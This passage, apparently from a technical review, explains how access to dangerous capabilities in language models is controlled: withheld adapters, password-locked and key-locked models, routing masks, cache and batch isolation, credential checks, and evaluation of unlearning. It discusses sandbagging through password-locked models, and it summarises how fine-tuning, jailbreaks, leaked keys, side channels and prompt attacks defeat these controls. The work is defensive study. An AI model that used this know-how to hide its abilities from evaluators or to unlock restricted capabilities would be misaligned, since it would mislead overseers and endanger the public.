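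*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) uses much smaller modules and chooses them by the user's permissions. In its hospital example, a cardiologist and a finance officer both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's answer draws on adapters trained on patient records and appointment notes. The finance officer has no permission for the patient data, so their answer draws on payroll and supply spending instead.

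The operator sorts its documents by who may see them and trains one LoRA adapter on each group. When a query arrives, a separate program compares it with sample text from every group and ranks the adapters by relevance. It skips any that the user may not use and attaches the most relevant of the rest to the base model. The operator can train a new adapter on new documents without changing the existing ones. To delete a document, the operator retrains only the adapter trained on it, which took up to 80 times less computation than fine-tuning on the whole collection again.

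To test the access control, Fleshman and colleagues trained adapters on pages from 21 websites. They gave the model the first half of a page and measured its perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

| Base model (7 billion parameters) | Perplexity with access | Perplexity without access |
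|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 4.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemma | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama 2 | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 28.2 |

The gap is wide, but part of it may not come from lost knowledge. In the runs without access, the model used the best adapter from another website, and an unsuitable adapter can make predictions worse. Testing the base model with no adapter would separate the two effects. Each adapter was also trained on its documents ten times, so the low figures probably reflect memorised pages more than knowledge of their subject.

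The base models had already been trained on large amounts of web text, and withholding an adapter does not remove what they learned from it. Roland and colleagues avoided this problem by adding their LoRA adapters to a base model trained on filtered data.

A user with several permissions may also have problems because adapters that work separately do not always work together, as in the LoRA experiments by Roland and colleagues. When Fleshman and colleagues averaged the two most relevant adapters instead of using the best one, Gemma's perplexity rose from 3.1 to 588, and with three adapters it reached 1,456. Falcon's rose only from 4.2 to 14.4.

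### A password in the prompt

A developer can avoid storing separate modules by training one model to withhold sensitive knowledge unless the prompt contains a password. The password is then the only gate, and the same weights that store the knowledge also control whether the model uses it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built password-locked models to find out whether safety evaluators could uncover a hidden capability. They trained a model to give strong answers when a problem came with the password, and to imitate a much weaker model when the password was missing or wrong. In coding, for instance, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to write programs as badly as a 1-billion-parameter model when it wasn't given the password.

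The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Because the locked models already had the skills, which they could not have learned from one example, fine-tuning only had to change when they used them.

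Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and fine-tuning on one skill could unlock others that the researchers had locked with different passwords. If a provider locked virology and exploit-writing with separate passwords, someone who fine-tuned the model on virology might recover both.

An attacker may not need good examples. Greenblatt and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. This recovered most of the locked ability in coding and in explaining errors in code. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

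A developer could build the password in from the start of training. In a toy experiment with 18-million-parameter models, models locked this way needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning, though the number was still small.

In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose using a password for real access control. The password, or key, is ten random tokens that an approved user puts in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. They train the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. When a medical question comes with the key, the preferred answer is detailed and the rejected one is a refusal. Without the key, the refusal is preferred.

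A version based on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model correctly chose whether to answer or refuse 99.8% of the time in the medical test. Its general abilities barely changed, with its score on a broad knowledge test falling from 65.2% before the training to 63.9%. However, the unrestricted questions in the medical test had nothing to do with medicine, so they were easy to tell apart from the restricted ones. Questions on related subjects, such as nutrition or cell biology, would have made the test more informative.

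In a second test, the key protected facts about invented authors, and the Llama 3 version correctly chose whether to answer or refuse 94.8% of the time. Only one in eleven test cases required a refusal, so a model that answered everything would have scored 90.9%.

Liu and colleagues tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every protected question. But an attacker has little reason to guess ten random tokens, and one with the weights would more likely fine-tune the model, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with theirs. SudoLM's training also leaves the protected knowledge in the weights and adds a refusal, so the same approach would probably work on it.

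If users of a hosted service can't fine-tune the model, a password could restrict a capability about as well as ordinary refusal training does. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their models against jailbreaks, so their results don't show how well a model carefully trained to require a password would resist them.

### A key that rearranges released weights

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) introduces Tiered Language Models, a method for developers who want to release a model openly without releasing everything it can do. Anyone can download all the weights and run them in their normal order, called the public arrangement. The key is a list of swaps that reorder the weights, rather than part of the prompt. An approved user who applies it gets a second model, called the keyed arrangement, with additional abilities.

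Each swap exchanges two MLP neurons or two attention heads (units that each perform a share of a layer's attention) from different layers. For example, if the key pairs a neuron in layer 2 with one in layer 9, then once the user applies the key, each neuron receives the inputs of the other's original layer and adds its output there. The swap moves parameters without changing their values. In the main experiments, the key moves about 5% of the parameters, called the tier parameters.

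Swapping parameters would damage an ordinary model. Randomly swapping 5% of the parameters of Qwen-3-8B, a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lowered its score on a broad knowledge test from 74.7% to 50.8%. A developer therefore has to train both arrangements of the parameters from the first step.

In the first stage, both arrangements train on the same public text. Only the keyed arrangement's errors update the tier parameters, while errors from both arrangements count equally in updating all other weights. The public arrangement still uses the tier parameters, but because its errors don't update them, it learns to depend on them as little as possible.

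In the second stage, the developer freezes all the other weights and trains the tier parameters on private data in the keyed arrangement. These parameters are also part of the public model, so the training program minimises

L = L_private + β · KL(public model before, public model now)

The first term is the loss of the keyed arrangement on the private data. The second measures how far the public arrangement's predictions have moved from what they were before this stage. For one position in a public text, it is

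KL = Σ p_before(w) · log[p_before(w) / p_now(w)]

summed over every possible next token w. It equals zero if the probabilities haven't changed and grows as they move apart. The researchers set β, the weight of this penalty, to 0.1. A smaller β let the keyed arrangement learn more of the private data, but public behaviour also drifted further.

El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters on English web text, then tested three private abilities. The larger model learned from 4 billion tokens of Spanish. Its loss on Spanish fell steadily in the keyed arrangement and did not improve in the public one, while its English stayed stable in both. The same model also learned to follow instructions, with another language model judging its answers. The keyed arrangement's win rate rose from about 50% to more than 85% within 500 training steps, and the public arrangement's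 dropped to about 15%.

The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies, each listing a person's age, profession, hobby and salary. Given three of these facts, the keyed arrangement gave the fourth correctly for every person, while the public arrangement never did.

Running both arrangements at every step roughly doubles the computation needed for pretraining. In a series of 180-million-parameter models, running the keyed arrangement only once every 20 steps added about 5% more computation and still achieved close to the same loss. These models also kept Spanish separate. The standard training runs used both arrangements at every step, so the attack results may not carry over to models that run the keyed arrangement less often. The public arrangement also needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss.

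The researchers extended the method to three keys, with German, Turkish and Spanish as the private abilities. The levels are nested, so a user at the second level gets German and Turkish, and a user at the third gets all three languages. Three keys therefore provide four capability profiles, while three independent modules would provide eight. A hospital that needed only the third ability would also have to receive the other two, which conflicts with least privilege.

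### Attacks on the rearranged weights

An attacker who downloads a Tiered Language Model has all its weights, including those trained on the private data. The design therefore depends on those weights being hard to use without the key. El Feghali and colleagues tested this in three ways.

The researchers first gave an imagined attacker 200 of the 400 biographies. The attacker fine-tuned the public arrangement on these and then tried to produce the facts in the other 200. For comparison, the researchers ran the same test on an ordinary model that had never seen any biographies and on a tiered model that had not yet learned them. All three models memorised the first 200 within a few passes, but none produced a correct answer about the other 200, even after 100 passes.

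This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacker's half of the invented biographies offered almost no clues to the missing facts. The researchers assigned professions, hobbies and salaries at random and gave no two people the same profession, hobby or salary, so knowing that one person is a dentist reveals almost nothing about anyone else. A general skill is much easier to recover from examples, because the same grammar applies to every Spanish sentence and a programming technique works on many problems. The skills that Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked with so few demonstrations were of this general kind.

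The test provides some evidence against a simple switch. If a password had hidden the biographies, training on half of them might well have brought back the rest, because the model would only have had to learn to answer without the password. El Feghali and colleagues contrast their result with the ease of unlocking password-locked models. But the two experiments differ in both the lock and what it hides, so we can't tell from the contrast which difference explains the results.

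The scoring could also miss a partial leak, because an answer counted as correct only if every token was right. For example, if fine-tuning had raised the probability of a person's true salary from one in a million to one in a hundred, the model would still have scored zero.

A more informative test would use Spanish. Researchers could take the model that learned Spanish under the key and a copy saved before it did, then fine-tune both in the public arrangement on the same small amount of Spanish. If the first model learned faster, its released weights would give an attacker a head start. The earlier copy is needed for comparison because any English model will learn some Spanish from enough text. El Feghali and colleagues report no such test for Spanish or for instruction-following.

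Their second attack assumed that part of the key had leaked. They applied randomly chosen portions of it, with 100 draws for each size, and asked the model for the biographies. Accuracy stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the key, then rose steeply. Someone recovering the key piece by piece would see almost no sign of progress in the answers. But the loss on English text might begin to fall before any biography appears, because the complete key produces a model that works well on ordinary English. An attacker with most of the key could also try fine-tuning the model to make up for the missing swaps.

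The third attack searched the weights for traces of the key. After the private training, the tier parameters in the MLP blocks tended to be smaller than neighbouring parameters. The attacker knew how many units the key moved and picked that number of the smallest. The attack reached an F1 score of about 54%. F1 combines the share of picks that are right with the share of targets found, and these shares are equal here because the attacker made as many picks as there were targets. A little over half of the picks were therefore correct, far more than chance would give when the key moves only about 5% of the parameters.

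This fingerprint narrows the attacker's search, though the attacker would still have to work out which units swap with each other. El Feghali and colleagues warn that a stronger attack could combine the fingerprint with other clues. They did not test attacks that search systematically for the swaps or analyze the model's internal activity, and they do not prove mathematically that the key is hard to recover.

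### What happens when a secret leaks

| Where the secret sits | Examples | What someone with the public weights has | Can a developer add it to a finished model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld weights | FlexOlmo, AdapterSwap | The base model, with nothing learned from the module's data | Yes |
| The prompt | Password-locked models, SudoLM | The full capability, hidden by training | Yes |
| The arrangement of released weights | Tiered Language Models | Every trained weight, in the public order | No |

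GRAM modules belong in the first row if the developer withholds them, with two differences. The developer cannot add them to a finished model, and GRAM's shared weights were also trained on some sensitive text.

On a hosted service with withheld weights, the operator can shut out someone using a stolen login by cancelling that user's permission, because the thief never had the module itself. SudoLM uses one fixed key for all approved users, so replacing a leaked key means retraining the model. With a Tiered Language Model, a leaked key would permanently unlock every copy that people have already downloaded, because the developer cannot recall them.

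El Feghali and colleagues prefer a key to a withheld adapter partly because the key is smaller. In a model with 180 million parameters, an adapter that learned Spanish about as well took up 3 MiB, and they calculate that an ideally compressed key would need less than 6 KiB. For a model with 100 billion parameters, they estimate 1.9 GiB for the adapter and 266 KiB for the key. That saving matters little to a hospital running the larger model, because the model itself takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

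They also argue that withholding adapters keeps outside researchers from studying part of the model. A secret key has much the same effect, because researchers can inspect every number in the file but can't run the private arrangement or check what it can do.

Some organisations need to run a model on their own machines, often to protect patient data. The developer then has to send them the restricted module or the key, and either one would work just as well for anyone who copied it.

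## The gate that decides whether a module runs

On a hosted service, a removable module is only as secure as the gate that decides whether it runs. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (Huang and Singh, 2026), an August preprint by two independent researchers, describes such a gate for mixture-of-experts models and tests it on two of them. The gate is designed so that no wording of a prompt can open it.

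### Four separate claims

Huang and Singh distinguish three claims about a restricted module, each of which needs its own evidence:

- The module did not run on a denied request. An operator can check this by recording which parts of the network ran.
- Training changed only the module. The developer can compare checksums of all the other weights before and after training. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if any number in the file does.
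- The module improves a stated task. The improvement is the average score with the module on, minus the average score of the original model, and it applies only to the benchmark that produced it.

None of these proves that the shared model lacks the capability. If the shared model learned virology from textbooks before anyone added a module, it can answer a denied user from its own weights, and the log will correctly record that no restricted module ran. Huang and Singh warn operators never to market a denial as proof that a user can't get the capability from the public model.

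### A mask before expert selection

The main experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly released model from Alibaba. Huang and Singh added 16 restricted experts to each of two layers near the end of the network, for a total of about 151 million new weights, and froze everything else. They trained the new experts on 8,524 examples of tool use, in which a model must write a correct command to an outside program. Tool use stood in for a sensitive capability, so the experiments did not directly test virology or any other dangerous subject.

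An ordinary router scores every expert for each token and picks the highest. Here the gate changes the scores first:

masked score of expert e = router score of e + m(e)

where m(e) is 0 if the request may use expert e and −∞ if it may not. Suppose two public experts score 2.1 and 0.4 on a token, and a restricted expert scores 9.0. If the operator only subtracted a penalty of 5, the restricted expert would still win with 4.0. With −∞ added, it loses to every public expert. The user's text can affect the router's scores, but it has no effect on the mask.

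At the two modified layers, the mask limits approved requests to the restricted experts and denied requests to the original public experts. In GRAM, by contrast, the core MLP always runs. Full separation makes the records easy to check, because any restricted expert in a denied request's record is an error.

The gate checks trusted metadata, which the operator's own systems attach to the request separately from the prompt. It grants access only if a designated field holds the logical value true. If the field is missing, has the wrong name, or contains a number or the word "true" stored as text, the gate denies access. Security engineers call this failing closed. A fault may temporarily lock out an approved laboratory, but it doesn't open the module to everyone.

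### One denied request from start to finish

Suppose a member of the public writes that they run an approved vaccine laboratory and tells the model to use its virology experts. Before processing any text, the server compares its model files with a signed manifest, a list of the exact files the operator approved. Then the request goes through five steps:

1. The operator's identity service looks up the account and finds no permission for virology. The claim in the message plays no part in this, and the gate records a denial.
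2. The gate turns the denial into a mask of −∞ for every restricted expert. If the server is processing several users' requests together, each request has its own mask.
3. The server looks for saved work that it can reuse. Attention computes intermediate results called keys and values for each token, and servers store them in a key-value cache so that they don't have to process the same text twice. Each cache carries a tag with the permission under which the model computed it, and the server rejects any whose tag doesn't match.
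4. At each modified layer, the router picks from the public experts, the only ones the mask leaves available.
5. The server logs the decision and the group of experts that processed each token.

The user may still get an answer about virology, written with whatever the public model knows.

The cache check covers a case that the first claim misses. A cache computed for an approved laboratory can contain traces of the restricted experts' output. If a denied request reused that cache, those traces could influence the answer even though no restricted expert ran during the request.

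### Tests of the gate

Huang and Singh wrote 64 test scenarios, eight in each of eight families. Three families rely on text alone: the user orders the model to ignore the denial, claims a higher authority, or mentions the restricted experts and tools by name. Two others omit or corrupt the permission metadata. Another mixes approved and denied requests in one batch. Of the last two, one switches a request from approved to denied and back, and the other runs a denied request with the cache from an approved one.

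These scenarios produced 56 approvals and 96 denials. No restricted expert ran in any of the 96 denials, and the approved requests used only restricted experts at the modified layers. If the 96 denials were a random sample of all possible denied requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. But the gate follows fixed rules, so the count matters less than whether the eight families cover the ways the rules or the code could fail. Huang and Singh chose the families themselves and acknowledge that the field needs test suites maintained by other people.

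An error in the program that writes a log can make the log wrong, so the researchers checked the log by attaching hooks, small recording programs, directly to all 32 restricted experts. The hooks counted 11,616 inputs, the same number as the log, and recorded no calls when denied requests ran one at a time. This is good evidence that the log was accurate, but not a formal proof, and the hooks did not inspect the low-level programs that run on the graphics chip.

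The second claim also held up. In three training runs with different random starting points, every restricted expert learned something and the frozen model's checksum never changed. Huang and Singh then repeated the design on the DeepSeek-V2-Lite model and found that no restricted expert ran in any of 100 denied requests.

A denied request does not always produce exactly the same text as the original model. The texts matched on DeepSeek and in one Qwen test. In another comparison, which ran the original model and the denied requests separately, 15 of 100 transcripts differed on one benchmark and 99 of 100 on another, although no restricted expert had run. Small numerical differences between batches can change a word, which then changes the rest of the answer. An operator who relied on comparing answers would have raised 114 false alarms.

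### An adapter that ran after a denial

For comparison, Huang and Singh trained LoRA adapters on the public experts of the same two layers, with the same data and nearly the same number of new weights. After the main experiments, they added a switch that was supposed to turn the adapters off for denied requests.

Hooks on 1,536 adapter components showed that the switch did not fully work. Over 200 requests, the components ran 2,887,794 times when the gate allowed them and 1,225 times when it denied them, or 0.04% as often. That is less than one denied call per component on average, which may mean the switch failed briefly rather than constantly. Huang and Singh don't trace the cause or establish whether the output of those calls reached the answers.

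Benchmark scores would not have revealed the problem. On ToolFailBench, a test of common mistakes in tool use, the success rate fell from 72% with the adapters allowed to 55% with them denied, and a perfect switch would have produced a similar drop. An operator who promises that a module never runs should therefore count executions instead of relying on the switch. The result applies to one implementation and doesn't show that adapters are impossible to gate. An operator could, for example, keep them off the servers that handle public requests.

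### Whether the module helped

The third claim, that the module improves a task, had mixed results:

| Model and benchmark | Cases | Original model | With restricted experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ToolMind (tasks similar to the training data) | 100 | 56.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen, ToolFailBench | 75 | 50.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen, CCTU (tool use under complex constraints) | 160 | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek, ToolMind | 100 | 9.0% | 36.0% |

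Qwen's gain on ToolMind comes from only five cases, and a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, would happen by chance about one time in sixteen. The evidence for the ToolFailBench gain is much stronger, with 16 cases that only the restricted experts got right and none that only the original model got right. Three AI judges that weren't told which model wrote each answer found a slightly smaller gain, from 26 correct cases to 40. Untrained copies of the experts, placed behind the same mask, did worse than the original model on both benchmarks, so the gains came from the training. The LoRA adapters scored 70.7% on ToolFailBench, about as well as the restricted experts.

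Huang and Singh kept the 160 CCTU cases sealed until they had finalized the model, the scoring and the statistics, then opened them once. The original model solved 24 cases and the model with restricted experts solved 23. The gate worked throughout, but the module behind it gave approved users no benefit on this benchmark.

ToolFailBench also shows that a model may still be able to do a task when the restricted module doesn't run. With every restricted expert off, denied requests still succeeded in 41 of the 75 cases, compared with 54 when approved. Qwen could already use tools before anyone added a module. If the task had been dangerous, a denied user would have succeeded more than half the time. How much a denial takes away depends on the shared model, so improving the gate can't change it.

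### What has to work for the guarantee to hold

The claim that restricted experts never run on a denied request holds only if certain software, hardware and records, together called the trusted computing base, all work correctly. Huang and Singh assume that an attacker can write any prompt but can't alter the permissions, the weights, the serving program or the machine.

| Part that must work | What a failure could cause | What the tests covered |
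|---|---|---|
| Identity and permission services | The wrong person gets a valid permission | Missing and malformed metadata only |
| Mask and routing code | A restricted expert runs on a denied request | 96 denials, with logs and hooks |
| Signed manifests | The server loads altered or outdated weights | Matching checksums, with no attempt to tamper |
| Key-value caches | A denied request reuses restricted results | Attempted reuse, which the server rejected |
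| Handling of mixed batches | One user's permission applies to another's request | Batches of eight requests |
| Audit log | A leak goes unnoticed | Agreement between hooks and log |

Tools need their own permissions, because the gate controls only the model. Huang and Singh didn't test several restricted modules at once or a service spread over many machines. A large company offering several capability profiles would need both.

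They also did not analyse side channels, which are indirect evidence of what a computer is doing, such as how long a task takes or how much memory it uses. Other researchers have studied side channels in ordinary language-model services, where many customers share the same machines.

### Users who share a cache

A model responds faster to cached text, and users can measure the difference. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, sent the same 2,119-token opening to a model twice. The first word took about 150 milliseconds without a cached copy and 33 with one. If all customers share a cache, a quick response reveals that somebody has recently sent the same text. Someone who knows every field of a form except one, such as an account number, can confirm a guess with a single request.

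Sharing caches across users was once common. Gu, Li and colleagues, in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, detected it at seven providers, including OpenAI. It happens because serving programs often look up cached text by its tokens without checking who sent it. Operators can fix this by adding a secret value for each user to the label under which they store the text, so that identical prompts from two users never match. Addagada measured the time difference on real hardware but tested a version of this defence only in simulation.

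For a gated module, the cache label also has to include the permission. Labels in vLLM, a widely used serving program, can include the identity of a LoRA adapter and an optional secret value, according to its documentation, *Automatic Prefix Caching*. A restricted module that isn't a LoRA adapter would presumably need its own entry in the label. Without one, a public user who sent the same text as a virology laboratory could receive a cache computed with the module on.

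Providers have since separated their customers' caches, but only by account. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no sharing between accounts that contacted them directly. Sharing reappeared at all three when requests came through OpenRouter, which forwards many customers' requests under its own credentials. At Groq, every test request found another customer's text in the cache, compared with 4.8% at OpenAI. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own credentials. A module gate could fail in the same way, because approving a forwarding service's account would give all of that service's customers access to the module.

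### Users who share a batch

Servers also process several users' requests together in a batch. In most language models these requests don't affect each other, but some mixture-of-experts systems limit how many tokens each expert can take from a batch. If one user's tokens fill an expert, another user's tokens may have to go without it. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, added such a limit to Mixtral, an openly released model, and exploited it to change the model's answer to another user's "1+1=" from 2 to 1. This was a toy demonstration in which the attacker controlled the rest of the batch, and Mixtral has no such limit by default. Shuffling the order of requests or raising the limit stopped the attack.

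The same kind of interference can reveal private text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, recovered 996 of 1,000 one-word messages from another user in the same batch. They used only the first two layers of Mixtral, with a routing method in which experts choose which tokens to process, and assumed the attacker had a copy of the model and could control the batch. Interference can also slow a service down. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RepetitionCurse*, found that some inputs send most of the work to a few experts and delay the first word of other users' answers by 20% to 148%.

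None of these attacks switches on a restricted expert for a denied user. A mask applied before routing also prevents denied users from crowding approved users out of the restricted experts, because denied users' tokens never compete for those experts. But approved users could still interfere with one another there, as could public users at the public experts. An operator who promises that customers are isolated therefore has to test the batching as well as the mask.

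### What the computer's activity gives away

An attacker may also be able to tell which experts ran. *GATEBLEED* (2025) reports a hardware side channel that identified which of two experts a small model had used, with perfect accuracy when the experts differed enough in size. The total number of tokens sent to each expert can also reveal information about the input. In *CipherGenome* (2026), a study of a model that reads DNA, these totals were enough to identify which of 16 groups of organisms a sequence came from 55% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Padding the counts with dummy work reduced this to 9%.

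An outsider could use such signals to learn that an organisation uses a restricted module, such as the virology module, and when. That could help a thief decide whose account to steal, though the signals wouldn't expose the virology itself.

Audit logs can expose much more. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a program to reconstruct text from a record of which experts processed each token. It recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. They used records from all 24 layers of a model and didn't test partial records, so a log of two layers, like Huang and Singh's, may reveal less. Still, anyone who obtained the log kept to show that a vaccine laboratory's access was proper could read part of the laboratory's unpublished research, so the operator should protect the log as carefully as the prompts.

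### Matching people to permissions

Even a gate that never fails only enforces a list of approved accounts, so someone still has to decide who goes on it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes matching verified credentials to categories of risk. Credentials help because the same question about how antibodies recognise a virus may come from a student, a vaccine developer, or someone who has split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces. Users can also invent any background in a prompt, but a credential checked elsewhere is harder to fake.

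Wybitul suggests starting with two levels. Everyday questions would need no verification. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, users would need an organisational email address and confirmation from their institution's authorised representative, and an outside company would check both. The operator would publish these requirements so that people could get their credentials in advance. It would still refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone.

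The proposal also includes a gate, whose steps run in a different order from those of Huang and Singh's. Wybitul, who co-wrote *Gradient Routing*, would train a small virology module together with a learned switch that turns it on whenever the model needs virology. When the switch turns on, a separate program would check the user's credentials. If they are missing, it would stop the answer, and the user would learn which verification they need. In borderline cases, the model would continue, with extra logging and a later review.

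This arrangement gives the operator a signal of what each request is about, which Huang and Singh's gate doesn't. But the switch responds to the user's text, so unusual wording might keep it off when it should be on, and harmless questions might turn it on. A switch that wrongly stays off still withholds the knowledge if only the module contains it, but if the shared model also contains some virology knowledge, the user gets an answer without any check. Wybitul presents the design as theoretical and reports no experiments.

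### Wrong approvals, stolen accounts and shared answers

An institutional email address shows where someone works but not what they intend to do, so a malicious laboratory employee would pass Wybitul's check. So would a malicious former employee whose address still works. Stricter checks catch more such people but also turn away more honest ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply for virology access and 10 of them are malicious. A check that rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones would let in one malicious user and refuse about 500 honest applicants. A stricter check that rejects 99% of the malicious applicants and 20% of the honest ones would have about a one in ten chance of letting in a malicious user, but it would refuse about 2,000 honest applicants.

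If someone steals an approved account, the gate still runs the module, because the trusted metadata still marks the account as approved. The operator can cancel the permission once it notices the theft, so the harm depends mostly on what the thief asks before then. Permissions that expire at the end of a project would shorten that time. Separate modules also limit the harm, since a stolen account approved only for virology doesn't unlock exploit-writing.

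Approved users can also pass answers on, deliberately or by storing them where others can read them. Huang and Singh exclude this from their guarantee, and no gate could prevent it, because the text has already left the system. Logs may help an operator identify who leaked an answer, but only after the leak. An approved user could also ask the model questions on other people's behalf, which may look like ordinary research to the operator.

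People whose work is legitimate but hard to document are the most likely to be refused by mistake. An independent researcher has no institution to vouch for them, and a small clinic may have nobody whose confirmation the outside company accepts. Wybitul acknowledges the unequal access, the loss of privacy and the extra friction, and expects better verification and classifiers to reduce them. Huang and Singh recommend that operators state the grounds for each level of access and let refused users appeal.

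Users also need to know when they have been refused. Huang and Singh's gate sends a denied request to the public experts, which may produce a fluent but less accurate answer. A doctor at that small clinic could rely on that answer without knowing that a more accurate version of the model exists, or that they could apply to use it.

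## Prompting attacks on the shared model

If the gate works, prompts can't turn on the virology module, because the gate doesn't read them. But a member of the public can still send any prompt to the shared model, which has learned general biology. In GRAM's 800-million-parameter experiment, about half of the virology batches also updated the shared model's weights. A clever prompt may therefore get some virology out of the shared model even when the module is off.

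A user could get the shared model to help with a restricted topic in three ways. If the developer trained the model to refuse a question that it could answer, a jailbreak can get past the refusal. If the model has the knowledge but doesn't show it when asked plainly, a better prompt may bring it out, which researchers call elicitation. The user can also supply the knowledge, for example by pasting a virology paper into the prompt and asking about it.

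Switching off the module should leave little virology that a jailbreak or a better prompt could recover, but it doesn't stop the model from using a paper pasted into the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on filtered data, then asked them 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. To measure what the weights contain, testers have to keep such text out of the prompts.

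### Four models to compare

If the shared model answers 36% of a set of virology questions correctly, that could reflect leftover virology, general biology or lucky guesses. To find out which, a tester needs three other models of the same size for comparison:

| Model | What its score shows |
|---|---|
| Shared model with the module off | What the public can get |
| Model trained on filtered data | What general knowledge and guessing can achieve |
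| Shared model with the module on | Whether the test can detect virology knowledge at all |
| Ordinary model trained on everything | What the public would get if the developer removed nothing |

The share of the module's benefit that remains when it is off is

(score with module off − score of filtered model) / (score with module on − score of filtered model)

Suppose the module-off model scores 36%, the filtered model 30%, the module-on model 70% and the ordinary model 72%. The module-off model scores six points above the filtered model, and the module-on model scores 40 points above it, so the share is 6/40, or 15%. With only 200 questions, the margin of error on the six-point difference is about nine points, so chance could explain it. The tester would need more than 1,000 questions to reduce the margin to four points.

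*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) provides a real case in which comparison with a filtered model changes the conclusion. It studied unlearning, which is further training intended to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. The models had learned facts about invented authors. The chance that at least one of 128 sampled answers to a question was correct averaged 89% for the original model and 75% for a model after unlearning. A model never trained on those facts scored 62%, so unlearning achieved more than the 14-point drop suggests. The 62% is presumably high because many of the facts were easy to guess, and the automatic scoring may also have accepted some wrong answers. With the original model standing in for the module-on model and the never-trained model for the filtered one, the formula shows that a little under half of the knowledge remained.

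A score far below the filtered model's is also a warning sign. The researchers' own unlearning method lowered the score to 4%, which they count as a success, but a model that lacked the facts would guess right much more often. The training has probably taught the model to avoid the correct answers, and another prompt might undo this.

The filtered model shows how well removal could work, but it is not a standard of safety, because it may be easy to retrain and a large filtered model might still infer dangerous facts. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that filtering in openly released protein models was effective and selective but did not necessarily hold up against fine-tuning.

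### When a refusal looks like ignorance

Most tests count a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses often can score low even if its weights contain the knowledge being tested. This is probably why GPT-6 Astra scored 15 points lower on OpenAI's biology test than GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights. A tester who saw only Astra's score would have underestimated what its weights contain.

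Developers can avoid this by testing a helpful-only model, a version without refusals. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to measure a dangerous capability, which are prompting a helpful-only model and fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task. In a test of a removable module, all four models should be helpful-only and have the same instruction tuning.

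An outside tester without a helpful-only version could use a jailbreak instead, but jailbreaks can make a model worse at the task. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. If a small experimental model fails a virology test under a jailbreak, the jailbreak may be the reason.

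A model can also look ignorant because it answers in the wrong form. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Guessing would give 25%, and the original model scored 66.5%. After unlearning with RMU, one of these methods, the model scored about 30%, but only 40% of its replies were a valid choice of A, B, C or D. The researchers scored each invalid reply as a guess, at 25%. About 40% of the valid replies were correct.

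In experiments by Reisizadeh and colleagues, another unlearned model scored 26% on questions of this kind, close to the 25% expected from guessing. That score is weak evidence that the knowledge was gone from its weights. When they added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and without any options it produced gibberish.

Multiple-choice tests can also overstate how much of a model's hidden ability has been recovered. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) altered the internal activity of a password-locked model that had an extra defence, and recovered 89% of its hidden ability by the multiple-choice measure. When the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the researchers estimated the genuine recovery at 35%. To find out whether the public could get a usable laboratory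 procedure, a tester has to read complete answers.

### When weak prompting looks like safety

Jang and colleagues also unlearned a model with another method, ELM. That model also scored about 30%, but 90% of its replies were in the right form, so it appeared to have lost the knowledge. Then one change to the prompts, which added no information about biology, raised its score to 57.3%, or 78% of the way from guessing to the original model's score. None of the other seven methods showed a comparable jump, perhaps partly because four of them had also reduced the model's general abilities.

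If the researchers had stopped one prompt earlier, they would have reported similar scores for the two models and missed that one still had most of its knowledge. Every failure to find the right prompt hides remaining knowledge in this way, so a developer who wants a favourable result has little reason to search hard. *REBEL* (2026) proposes a stricter criterion, that no rewording of a question should reliably bring out knowledge that has been removed. Testers can't try every rewording, so they can show that a model fails this criterion but never that it passes.

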